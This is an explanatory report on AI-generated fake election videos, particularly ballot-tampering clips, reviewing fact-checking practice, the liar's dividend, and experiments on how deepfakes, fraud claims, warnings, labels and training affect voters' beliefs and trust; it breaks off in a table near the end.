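The clip of masked police at a polling station is a real case. Lead Stories found the creator's AI label on the TikTok original and published its check on 17 September 2026, the day after the clip appeared on X. Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, rated the video 100% likely to be AI-generated. The fact-checker, Ed Payne, also noted that the men resembled immigration agents but wore clothing marked "Police".

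Payne then searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no reports of such an incident. He concluded that there was "no credible evidence that this incident ever occurred".

The creator's label is the best evidence in this check. Without it, the verdict would have depended on one detector and two searches that found nothing. The searches were narrower than they look because one of the search terms was "polling station", and American reporters usually write "polling place". Payne doesn't mention asking an election office, and the post didn't name one.

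The check was quick. The time stamps on the archived pages Payne links to, from the X post to the last news search, span 49 minutes. That excludes writing, editing and anything he did before saving the first page.

### Why "no evidence" is often the strongest verdict

The TikTok label was enough to call the masked-police footage AI-generated, but neither it nor any other check could rule out that masked police had entered a polling station somewhere. When an event has no named place or date, checkers can usually conclude only that there is no evidence it happened.

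The strength of this verdict depends on how likely a real event would be to leave evidence. Masked police walking among voters would have many witnesses with phones. If such an event would reach the news 95% of the time, finding no report cuts the odds that it happened to a twentieth of what they were. A worker alone with a shredder may have no witnesses except the person filming. If only 30% of such events would reach the news within a few days, finding no report cuts the odds only to 70% of what they were.

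Checkers learn much more from searching a nearly complete record. Newsroom America describes how Lead Stories checked a supposed Truth Social post in which Donald Trump declared victory in the midterms. Lead Stories searched his account and a separate archive of his posts, and found the post in neither. A county's ballot log is a similar record, so checkers can reach a firmer verdict when a video's caption names a county.

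### When to publish, and in what words

Correcting a false claim can introduce it to people who would never have seen it, as Yilma and Luther (2025) warn about health misinformation in *From Margins to Mainstream*. Staying silent is risky too. The American Press Institute describes a study by Whitney Phillips in which journalists listed the dangers of amplifying a falsehood and of doing nothing. Some researchers use "tipping point" for the moment when journalists feel they can no longer ignore a false story. The Center for Journalism Ethics (2024) uses the same idea in a guide for local reporters and adds that people tend to trust local sources.

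No fixed number of views marks that point. A few hundred views of the shredder clip on one account wouldn't justify an article. The radio host's post probably would, because it takes the claim to a new audience and accuses a particular office.

A newsroom can publish before it finishes checking, as long as it separates what it knows from what it doesn't. On Election Day 2026, AP reported that some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, had received false texts about changes to polling places. The county said it hadn't sent them, and election watchdogs didn't know who had or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. Voters needed to know immediately that the texts were false, even before anyone had identified the sender.

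Some details are better left out until they are certain. The Minnesota Star Tribune analysed videos of a fatal shooting by a federal officer in Minneapolis and considered reporting that the officer had left the scene. Its journalists could track him by his haircut through several clips, but they held the claim back because they lost sight of him for a few frames, according to Poynter.

Newsrooms also have to decide how much of the clip to show. Lead Stories embedded the X post in its article about the masked police, which lets readers recognise the video but may give the post more views. A still image with "no evidence" printed across it would be safer, because the words stay with the picture if someone copies it. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* recommends that newsrooms explain how they verified an image wherever it appears, including in captions and on social media.

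For the shredder clip, a fair verdict might read:

> We found no evidence that this happened. The video does not name a place, and we could not identify who made it. Alder County's envelopes are a different colour, and its records account for every envelope it had logged. A detector rated the clip as probably AI-generated, but such tools make mistakes.

The reporter doesn't have enough evidence to call the video "fake," but calling it "unverified" would leave out how much of the evidence suggests that it is. Listing the checks also lets other people repeat them, which the WITNESS researchers consider essential now that AI can fabricate footage and citations.

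### Small offices and less federal help

These checks depend on someone at the election office having time to answer. Speakers at a meeting of researchers just before the midterms said that election officials need more resources and expertise, and that there is a sizable communication gap between officials and AI companies (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). *Governing* reports that offices also lack the staff to monitor or answer misinformation in every language their communities speak.

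Making a false claim is much faster than checking it. In GIJN's *Reporter’s Guide to Detecting AI-Generated Content*, van Ess writes that traditional fact-checking takes hours or days, while generating misinformation with AI takes minutes. Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* puts the time needed to check an image or video at a few minutes to several hours. This gap existed before AI, since putting a false caption on an old video takes seconds.

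A video can keep spreading even after a platform responds quickly. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes two videos that smeared Democratic Senate candidates in October. X removed the first posts and suspended the accounts, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares.

State and local offices also have less federal help than they did in 2024. The cybersecurity agency CISA froze its election work in 2025, according to CNN (2026). In NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, Georgia's Secretary of State says his state had 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that the administration has dismantled centres that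 tracked foreign influence. Sources in DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) describe weaker cooperation with both states and industry.

The Department of Homeland Security disputes that this is neglect. Its spokesperson told NOTUS that CISA was concentrating on its statutory mission and was committed to giving states timely threat intelligence. Missouri's Republican Secretary of State said he wasn't concerned about the lack of federal support.

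Most of the NOTUS article concerns hacking, and a county can recognise its own envelopes without an intelligence agency. For ballot videos, losing federal help probably matters more when trying to find out who made them. Federal agencies blamed Russia for the Bucks County video within a day. CISA didn't respond when reporters asked about the two Senate videos in 2026, and Linvill, the Clemson researcher, linked them to Storm-1516 through the accounts that had shared them.

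Newsrooms have started to pool their work. Before the midterms, Lead Stories joined AP and five other newsrooms in tracking election misinformation, which could spare each of them from checking a clip that another has already checked.

### What offices prepare in advance

Election offices can do much of the work before a video appears. *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, 2026) notes that false claims tend to follow the same pattern in every election, so an office that expects a story about shredded ballots can write most of its answer in advance. The U.S. Alliance for Election Excellence's *Checklist for Combating Election Misinformation* includes setting up a rapid response programme, monitoring the media, and building relationships with local journalists and fact-checkers. If the Alder County official already knows the reporter, a photograph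 of the envelope may arrive in minutes.

An office can also publish photographs of its ballots, envelopes and counting room, so that anyone can compare them with a video without calling the office. But forgers can use the same photographs to make better props or to guide a video generator. A sensible compromise is to publish the features that voters see anyway and keep a few others private, much as the Bucks County district attorney withheld some of her reasons for calling that video fake.

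Officials usually rehearse with tabletop exercises, in which they talk through an invented crisis. ABC News describes a 2024 series in Arizona in which some scenarios involved deepfake videos and cloned voices meant to confuse poll workers or discourage voting. One scenario included a fake news headline about officials moving the election to the next day because of shootings. Howard writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Elections* that the organisers of one statewide exercise made a deepfake of the Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, with his consent. Minnesota now uses private companies to run the exercises that the federal government used to provide, but its Secretary of State told NOTUS that intelligence briefings are much harder to replace.

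The Brennan Center's *How Election Officials Can Mitigate AI Threats to the 2024 Election* (2024) likewise advises offices to practise a crisis communications plan. The evidence that this works is mostly anecdotal. infonews.ca credits officials' preparation for Bucks County's quick response, but the video there was also easy to disprove. Even a prepared office would have had a much harder time with the shredder clip, at least until the radio host named a county.

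## What do fake videos do to voters' beliefs, trust and votes?

Political deepfakes can convince a large minority of viewers that something false happened, but experiments have not found them more convincing than fake text or audio. No published experiment seems to have tested an AI-generated ballot scene. In the most similar experiments, claims of voter fraud slightly lowered people's confidence in elections. The effect was no longer detectable a week later in the one experiment that measured it again. No study has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election.

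A viewer of a ballot-tampering video might believe that the tampering happened, lose trust in the election, lose trust in news, or vote differently (or not at all). Any of these can happen without the others. Someone may recognise the shredder clip as fake but still trust the news less afterwards, or believe it and still vote as planned. Researchers have measured the effects on belief and both kinds of trust, though rarely together. The deepfake experiments described below asked people how they would vote, but didn't check what they did on election day.

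### Do people believe what they see?

One of the first experiments used a 2018 deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. In the full version, the actor Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. The researchers showed 2,005 British adults either the full version or a cut of 4 or 26 seconds without the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever used that insult. About 15% of those who saw the shorter cut said yes, compared with 16% for the longer cut and 17% for the full version. These differences could easily be due to chance. The main effect of the cuts was to leave more people unsure, with 35% to 37% answering "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal.

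People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, so the researchers concluded that deepfakes can reduce trust by creating uncertainty. But the reduction was only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and the experiment had no group that watched an unrelated video. The insult was also very out of character for Obama, so a more plausible fake might have fooled more people.

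A larger American experiment compared deepfakes with simpler fakes. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with a professional actor. In autumn 2020 they showed people a Facebook-like feed of real news stories. For some participants, the feed also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had recently run for president, presented as a video, an audio clip, a text story or an openly acted sketch. The experiment had 5,724 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video deceived 42% of its viewers, the audio 44% of its listeners and the text 42% of its readers. Nieman Lab reported from an early version of the paper that the video lowered people's warmth towards Warren by 4.5 points out of 100, which was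 not significantly more than the text or audio did.

These results are reassuring about video in particular, but not about false stories in general, since a plain text story deceived two people in five. They also concern a named politician whom viewers already had opinions about. The claim that workers are shredding ballots has circulated in text for years, and a fake video might add apparent proof, but nobody has tested this.

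In a second task, the same people tried to pick out deepfakes from a feed of eight news videos. Only 21% identified a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax, whereas 89% identified one of Trump announcing his resignation. The researchers suggest that the more sensational an event is, the less believable it becomes. A ballot-shredding scene might therefore be less believable to someone who trusts the count, and would be shocked by it, than to someone who thinks ballots disappear at every election.

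Fewer experiments have used recent tools. In Ireland, researchers made deepfakes at home about two leading politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, mixed them with true news stories, and asked participants whether they remembered each event. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the fakes could create false memories but may not have worked better than plain text, the same pattern as in 2020.

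Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, tested 632 Americans with videos that students had made using publicly available tools. The participants didn't know that the study was about deepfakes. When the researchers told them afterwards that the video might have been AI-generated, 58.7% of those who had watched a synthetic one still thought it was real, and 16.4% identified it as fake. They did worse than people in detection experiments who knew from the start to look for AI, but their situation was probably closer to that of someone scrolling through a feed. However, the videos showed a speaker arguing for or against a policy, so the study didn't measure whether viewers would believe that a crime shown in a fake video had taken place.

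### Claims of fraud and trust in elections

Several experiments have tested how people respond to claims that an election was rigged. For *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2021), Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues surveyed 4,283 Americans just after the 2018 midterms. Some saw four real tweets in which prominent Republicans, including Trump, alleged fraud without evidence. Others saw eight such tweets, and a comparison group saw tweets unrelated to politics. Everyone then answered questions about the election, such as whether officials had counted the ballots fairly.

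Seeing four tweets lowered confidence in the election by 0.147 standard deviations, and seeing eight lowered it by 0.168. A fall of 0.147 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The drop occurred mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Support for democracy didn't change. Another group saw fact-checks after the four tweets, but their confidence was still measurably lower than the comparison group's.

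The difference between seeing four tweets and seeing eight was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that extra claims may add little once people have seen a few, so one more ballot video might make hardly any difference in a feed already full of similar claims. But the tweets came from politicians whom many participants supported. An anonymous clip lacks that authority, which might make it less persuasive, though it might also be more persuasive because it looks like evidence rather than opinion.

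The evidence is less clear outside experiments. Berlinski and colleagues describe surveys that followed the same voters through the 2016 election, when Trump was frequently alleging fraud. Before the vote, his supporters' confidence in elections didn't measurably change, and Democrats' confidence rose. After Trump won, his supporters became more confident. Whether their candidate wins can evidently affect people's confidence more than the fraud claims they have heard.

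The closest experiment to a test of fake ballot-tampering videos used a real video of Trump alleging voter fraud. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, in *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, showed it to one group before the 2024 election and surveyed the participants again a week later. Trust in the accuracy of the vote count fell immediately after the video, but they found no evidence of an effect after a week. They slightly overstate this result in their summary by claiming that no effects last that long. The summary omits the number of participants and the size of the effects, so readers can't rule out a small lasting drop.

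Belief in fraud is persistent, even if the effects of individual messages fade this quickly. For *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues surveyed Americans six times between August 2020 and January 2023 and asked how many cases there were of six kinds of fraud, including stealing or tampering with ballots. Between the surveys before and after the 2020 election, more than 75% of people kept their answers in the same range, either hundreds of cases or fewer, or thousands or more. In later surveys the figure was at least 85%. Trump supporters became more likely to believe in widespread fraud after he lost, and by 2022 this belief had declined only slightly.

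These findings could be reconciled if people's beliefs about fraud depend on their party, the election result and what political leaders keep repeating, and any single message changes those beliefs only briefly. In that case, a fake ballot video would matter most when a politician repeatedly cites it. Timing might also matter, since an effect that lasts three days is harmless in August but could be important on the night of a disputed count.

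Many people also never see such material. About half of the Americans whose web browsing Lavigne and colleagues tracked visited no page about election fraud. However, the data didn't include posts people saw on social media, where ballot videos usually spread.

None of these experiments used AI-generated footage of ballots. *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy* (Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca, 2025) describes a related experiment planned for December 2025 with about 3,500 Australians. It examines how the use of AI affects confidence in elections and trust in the authorities that investigate them. But the participants were to read short descriptions of scenarios, so it wouldn't show what people conclude from watching footage of ballots.

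### How people say they would vote

Amacher and colleagues came closer to measuring votes. They invented a ballot initiative about federal housing assistance, so that nobody would have strong feelings about it, and asked participants how they would vote. Each participant then watched one of four videos (real or AI-generated, for or against the initiative) and answered again. The researchers found no significant difference between the real and AI-generated videos in how much answers changed, and concluded that deepfakes influence voters "just as effectively" as real media.

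The data do not fully support this conclusion. No group answered the question twice without seeing a video, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. The researchers also ignored the direction of each change, so someone who turned against the initiative after watching a video in favour of it counted as influenced, just like someone the video had persuaded.

The sample was also small for showing that two things are equally effective. If half of the 632 people watched each kind of video, the margin of error on the difference between them is about

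1.96 × √(1/316 + 1/316) ≈ 0.16 standard deviations,

which is as large as the whole effect of the fraud tweets on confidence in elections. The AI-generated videos could have been noticeably weaker or stronger than the real ones without the study detecting it.

Researchers would learn little about ballot-tampering videos from even a perfect version of this experiment, because those videos don't argue for a candidate or a policy. If they affect voting, they probably do so by convincing people that their vote won't count. That could keep some people at home or make others angry enough to turn out, so someone making a video to help one side couldn't be sure which would happen.

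### The liar's dividend

Fake videos can also do harm by making real ones easier to deny. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this effect. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Axios that this is a bigger worry than people being fooled by AI.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a calculation that a reasonable voter might make. The voter sees a recording that has passed a detector and asks how likely it is to be fake anyway. If recordings carry no signatures, the answer follows from Bayes' rule:

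D = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Here π is the share of such recordings the voter believes are fake, s is the share of fakes the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. D is the remaining doubt, which someone can exploit to deny a real recording.

The detector in the newsroom example caught 80% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of real clips. With 2% of clips fake, a clip that passed had only a 0.4% chance of being fake. But a voter who believes half of all political clips are fake should have 17% doubt about a clip that passes. If nobody has run a detector, D equals π, so this voter's doubt would be 50%.

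Because π is a belief, news stories about deepfakes can raise it even if the number of deepfakes stays the same. AI-generated images made up about 6% of the election images in the Canadian sample, but a liar's benefit depends on the share people imagine. Public warnings about AI video could therefore help liars if the warnings lead people to overestimate how common fakes are.

Real voters don't reason only by probabilities, though. Some also dismiss genuine footage that doesn't suit their side, even when no politician has told them to. In Barari and colleagues' second task, 50% of Republicans but 20% of Democrats believed a genuine clip of Obama that made him look bad, while 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19.

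### Does calling a real video fake work?

The main evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two experiments some watched the video instead. Some participants were then shown a denial that the researchers had invented for the politician, while others were shown no response.

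The researchers wrote two kinds of denial. One appealed to uncertainty, suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. It drew on statements like one by Alfonso Dastis, a Spanish foreign minister, who dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 as "fake photos". The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round. The table shows how much each denial raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing. It covers the two experiments that included video.

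| Experiment | Kind of denial | After a text report | After a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Uncertainty | +0.19 | No significant effect |
| February 2021 | Blaming opponents | +0.15 | No significant effect |
| November 2022 | Uncertainty | +0.24 | No significant effect |
| November 2022 | Blaming opponents | +0.21 | +0.14 |

The tactic clearly worked against text reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile. Claiming that the story was false also worked better than apologising, and at least as well as a denial that didn't mention misinformation.

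The politician's denial mostly failed against video, working in only one of four attempts. These failures are less conclusive than the successes because the groups that watched videos were fairly small. With about 420 people per group in 2021 and 715 in 2022, the study could have missed a benefit of around 0.1 standard deviations. The comparison between text and video is also slightly uneven, because the politician simply called the text report untrue but claimed that somebody had deepfaked the video, which is a bolder accusation.

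The exception came in the later experiment. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, which may have made the claim more believable. Schiff and colleagues also note that the second experiment took place just after the 2022 midterms, when partisan feeling was high. Either explanation would suggest that the tactic works better during an election today than it did in 2021. All the video results come from before Veo 3 and Sora 2, when it was much less plausible to call a video a deepfake.

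It is less clear why the denials worked. In the experiment with the clearest question, the share of people who believed the politician had made the remarks fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier experiments found no significant change in belief, so some people may have supported the politician more while still thinking the story was true. The denials had no detectable effect on trust in the media. In most comparison groups, only about a quarter of people said they trusted the media, so there may have been little trust to lose.

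Outside experiments, politicians have also dismissed recordings as AI-generated. Cakiroglu and colleagues report that in 2025 Donald Trump said AI had made a White House video after his staff had confirmed it was genuine. It's unclear from this case whether he was lying or mistaken, or how many people believed him. In a Sudanese case described in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a politician called a recording AI-generated, and most people who commented on it rejected the denial. The paper warns, however, that comments are an unreliable guide to what people believe.

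### Denying real footage of a ballot problem

Suppose an election worker films a colleague throwing a tray of sealed mail ballots into a bin. The video is real, but the county's election director says it is AI-generated.

The experiments by Schiff and colleagues suggest that video is hard to deny, but their videos showed well-known people speaking. The colleague with the tray is a stranger in an ordinary room, which makes it hard to disprove a fake ballot scene and also hard to defend a real one. Dismissing a real ballot video as fake would therefore probably work better than denial did in the experiments.

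The director would also have an advantage that a politician in a scandal lacks. Election offices have truthfully denied many false ballot videos, including the Bucks County one, so a reasonable voter has learned to take such denials seriously. Partisanship would also matter, since the winning candidate's supporters would have a reason to accept the denial and the loser's supporters would have a reason to reject it.

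Evidence outside the video could expose the lie. The worker can hand over the phone with the original file, name the room and the time, and identify the colleague. If staff had already logged the ballots, a recount would show that some were missing. A false denial is therefore risky for an official whose office keeps good records. It is much safer when the worker is anonymous and the only surviving copy was downloaded from social media.

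Someone could also dismiss real footage of a properly run election as fake. Atlantic Council (2024) describes how Trump denied that the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were real. He was rejecting evidence of an opponent's popularity, rather than escaping blame. A losing candidate could similarly claim that a county's livestream of an orderly count was AI-generated. That would make it harder to rebut a cropped or staged video by showing people the full recording, which is one of the best responses.

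### How worried should people be?

In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 people who work on AI disinformation. Respondents rated the threat of political deepfake video at 6.31 on a seven-point scale, and 78% named election interference by deepfake video as an urgent near-term risk, far more than named any other risk. These results measure experts' concern and aren't evidence of how often such interference happens. They may also overstate concern in the field, because the researchers contacted 454 people directly and those who were already worried may have been more likely to reply.

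A better argument for alarm is that even a small effect can do harm. Some elections are decided by a few hundred votes, and a ballot-tampering video can do damage without changing any votes. Distrust in elections appears to have contributed to threats of violence against the people who run them. Berlinski and colleagues note that many observers partly blamed false fraud claims for the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. If a video's caption names a county, its election staff could face threats within hours, whether or not the video convinces most viewers.

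Simon and Altay (2025) make the most detailed argument for calm in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that persuading large numbers of people is very difficult by any method. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements in the 2024 US presidential election, yet research on campaigning finds tiny effects. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections, and nine further experiments gave the same average. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly.

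Simon and Altay also point out that people consistently think others are easier to influence than themselves, which could explain why fear of deepfakes is widespread. They cite a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a deepfake could swing many votes from one candidate to another. It is less relevant to ballot-tampering videos, which are mainly meant to undermine confidence in the count. In one study that Simon and Altay cite, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and found no effect on how legitimate those people thought the election was. But ordinary political advertisements mostly praise or attack candidates. Confidence did fall when Berlinski and colleagues showed people direct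 claims of fraud.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Simon and Altay think AI distracts from politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, which they consider much more important, and from other threats such as the intimidation of election officials. But fake ballot videos can contribute to both problems, because a politician can use one to discredit an election, and anger at the video can lead to intimidation. Still, a politician with a large following can do the same with a tweet, as in 2018, or with a cropped clip, so AI may add little harm.

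The evidence is therefore more reassuring about votes than about trust. Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025, soon after the release of Veo 3, but better video wouldn't weaken their argument much because the argument rests on how people respond to persuasion. It would be weaker if experiments showed that realistic footage of fraud affects people more than a written claim does.

### Why nobody has shown that a deepfake changed a result

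To show that a deepfake changed an election result, a researcher would need to know who saw it, how they voted, and how they would have voted without it. Platforms rarely reveal who watched a clip, ballots are secret, and the same voters see thousands of other messages. The biggest obstacle is that researchers cannot observe the same election without the video.

Slovakia's 2023 election shows how hard it is to tell whether a fake changed the result. Shortly before the vote, a fake audio clip circulated in which a candidate seemed to discuss election fraud and, as the Atlantic Council notes, raising the price of beer. The candidate's party came second, but that result is equally consistent with the clip costing it the election and with the party losing anyway. Polls taken before and after the clip wouldn't isolate its effect, because other things happened in those days too.

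A database of fake videos, however large, can show that a fake existed and sometimes how many views it got, but not what its viewers would have thought without it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) documents many AI-generated videos of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing invented fines, taxes and restrictions. It says it can't assess how far they affected public attitudes or behaviour, though it adds that the conditions for an effect were present.

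Experiments do have a comparison group, but they can't easily detect effects of the size that would matter. Suppose a ballot-tampering video keeps one in every 1,000 viewers from voting, in an election with 60% turnout. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, each of two groups would need about

7.84 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.001² ≈ 3.8 million people.

No deepfake experiment has been nearly that large. Yet if 800,000 voters in one state saw the video, that would mean 800 lost votes, more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000.

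That example is a worst case. Most viewers of a viral clip live in other states, many wouldn't have voted anyway, and the lost votes would have to come almost entirely from one side. Elections as close as Florida's are very rare. A deepfake is therefore unlikely to have decided any particular election, but if one did, existing studies would probably have missed it.

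## Do warnings, labels and early corrections help?

Most of these remedies reduce belief in fakes a little, but some also reduce belief in real footage. General warnings about deepfakes probably do more harm than good. Labels on particular clips work better, although many people still rely on a video after accepting that it is fake. Training in spotting fakes had no clear effect two weeks later. The most relevant evidence is on prebunking (warning people about a false claim or technique before they encounter it), because researchers have tested it on claims of election fraud. They tested the other remedies on confessions, scandals and viral pictures, so those results may not apply to ballot videos.

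### General warnings

A general warning is supposed to make people look more closely at videos, but this helps only if looking closely lets them tell real videos from fake ones.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments in 2020. In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a face-swapped version. Some in each group also saw a notice that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the notice raised belief that the video was a deepfake by 0.5 points among people who saw the fake and 0.73 points among those who saw the real recording. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but the experiment found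 no sign that the notice helped people tell the fake from the real recording.

The other experiment used real footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. The 1,925 participants all knew which party he belonged to. With the notice about deepfakes, which was accurate, 34.6% thought the video was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% without it. The notice also led fewer people to accept the fact that Romney had once supported access to abortion, a drop of 14.1 percentage points. The researchers asked these questions soon after the video, so the results don't show how quickly the suspicion fades.

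A smaller experiment had more favourable results. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed Americans a video of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting he took a bribe. A general warning cut the share who judged him guilty based on the video from 86.5% to 62.5% when the video was fake, and from 89.7% to 82.1% when it was real. But each group had only about 40 people, and the difference between the two drops wasn't statistically significant. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings.

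### Labels on a single clip

A label gives viewers information that they often can't get by looking, and it casts doubt only on the clip it is attached to. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, some labelled and some not. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. The researchers measured belief in the same session, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

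In one experiment, labeling an image only as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while labeling it as manipulated lowered belief by 0.27. The AI label had no significant effect on people's willingness to share the post. It is easier to apply, though, because a platform can add it automatically when it finds a watermark, whereas somebody has to check the story before calling a post misleading.

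The AI label may be weak because people don't take "AI made this" to mean "this is false". *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labels made no significant difference, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Disregarding the label is reasonable for an argument, which can be sound whoever wrote it, but would be a mistake for footage of a crime, which is evidence only if a camera recorded the event.

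Some people seem to rely on a video even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested a warning that the particular video was a deepfake, and 47.1% of the participants who saw the warning still judged Carter guilty because of the fake video. In another of their experiments, a fake video showed a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat, and the warning cut the share who believed her guilty from 87.5% to 56%. Across three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the participants who accepted that the video was fake relied on it anyway. Only 10% to 12% judged Carter guilty when noise covered his confession.

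These figures may exaggerate the problem. Carter doesn't exist, so some participants may have answered as they would about a character in a film, who can be guilty even though the film is fiction. People might be better at ignoring a fake video about a real county.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the Arizona video, in which an anonymous speaker accuses officials. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced its influence, but warned participants still thought the politician guiltier than participants who hadn't seen the video did. Even when a voiceover also said that the witness had fraud convictions,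 the video kept about half of its effect.

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. Viewers who learn that the witness is fake still don't know who drove the car, and the only name they have is the one the witness gave. If this is right, whoever corrects a ballot video should explain what really happened whenever they can. Delaware County could do this in 2020 because its workers were copying damaged ballots. No such explanation is possible for TIME's shredder clip, because the event it shows never happened.

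### Corrections after the clip

Fact-checks usually reach people after they have seen a video. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, or of a moderate Dutch politician attacking immigrants. A fact-check shown immediately afterwards made people less likely to believe the video but didn't repair the politician's reputation. General tips on spotting false news, shown before the video, did almost nothing. The damage to the politician's reputation had mostly faded within a week.

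By contrast, Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fact-checks reduced the harm from fake scandal videos. The two results may differ because most of Hameleers' participants already doubted the videos, so a fact-check had little to correct. Dan also found that fake videos damaged reputations while text-only fakes did not, whereas Barari and colleagues found video no more harmful than text.

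Corrections by other users, such as X's Community Notes, can combine a label with an explanation. The evidence on them is mainly about how posts spread. Posts spread more slowly once a note appears, but most false posts never get one. None of the experiments above tested whether such notes change beliefs. Wittenberg and colleagues' study came closest, with a label saying that independent fact-checkers had reviewed the post. The label lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations and made people less willing to share the post. A note by strangers might have less authority than that label, or more among people who distrust fact-checkers.

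### Training people to spot fakes

Training is meant to give people specific signs to look for instead of a vague suspicion. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of short training among 1,200 Americans, using still images. The most effective kind explained common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, and showed an example of each. People who received it recognised 74.3% of the fakes, compared with 61.3% in an untrained group. Written tips without pictures raised the figure to 68.8%. The other three kinds, which were a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work, had no significant effect.

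After two weeks, none of the trained groups scored significantly higher than the untrained group. The group that had seen examples scored 68.4%, compared with 63.5% for the untrained group, so a small benefit may have lasted, but the study was too small to confirm it.

In the study by Geissler and colleagues, participants correctly recognized 84.0% of real images without training and 80.0% after the training with examples. The uncertainty range for this difference runs from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of about nine, so the training could have done no harm or could have substantially reduced recognition of real images. The data therefore don't establish the researchers' claim that their training maintained trust in real images.

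Some evidence suggests that training also works for video. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games both helped people spot AI-generated video and audio of politicians. But this training teaches people to look for flaws that are gradually disappearing as generators improve. It could also make people more likely to believe a staged video like the Bucks County clip, because the hands and shadows in it are real.

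### The cost to real footage

A remedy that lowers belief in fakes more than in real footage can still do harm overall, because real clips are far more common. Suppose it lowers belief in fakes by g percentage points and belief in real clips by c points, and a share q of the clips it affects are fake. If believing a fake and rejecting a real clip are equally bad, the remedy helps only when

q·g > (1 − q)·c, which means q > c / (g + c).

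The table applies this to the experiments that tested both kinds of material. The last column gives the share of fakes above which the remedy does more good than harm.

| Remedy | Effect on fakes | Effect on real material | Share of fakes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning, essential oils (Ternovski and colleagues) | 0.5 scale points | 0.73 scale points | 59% |
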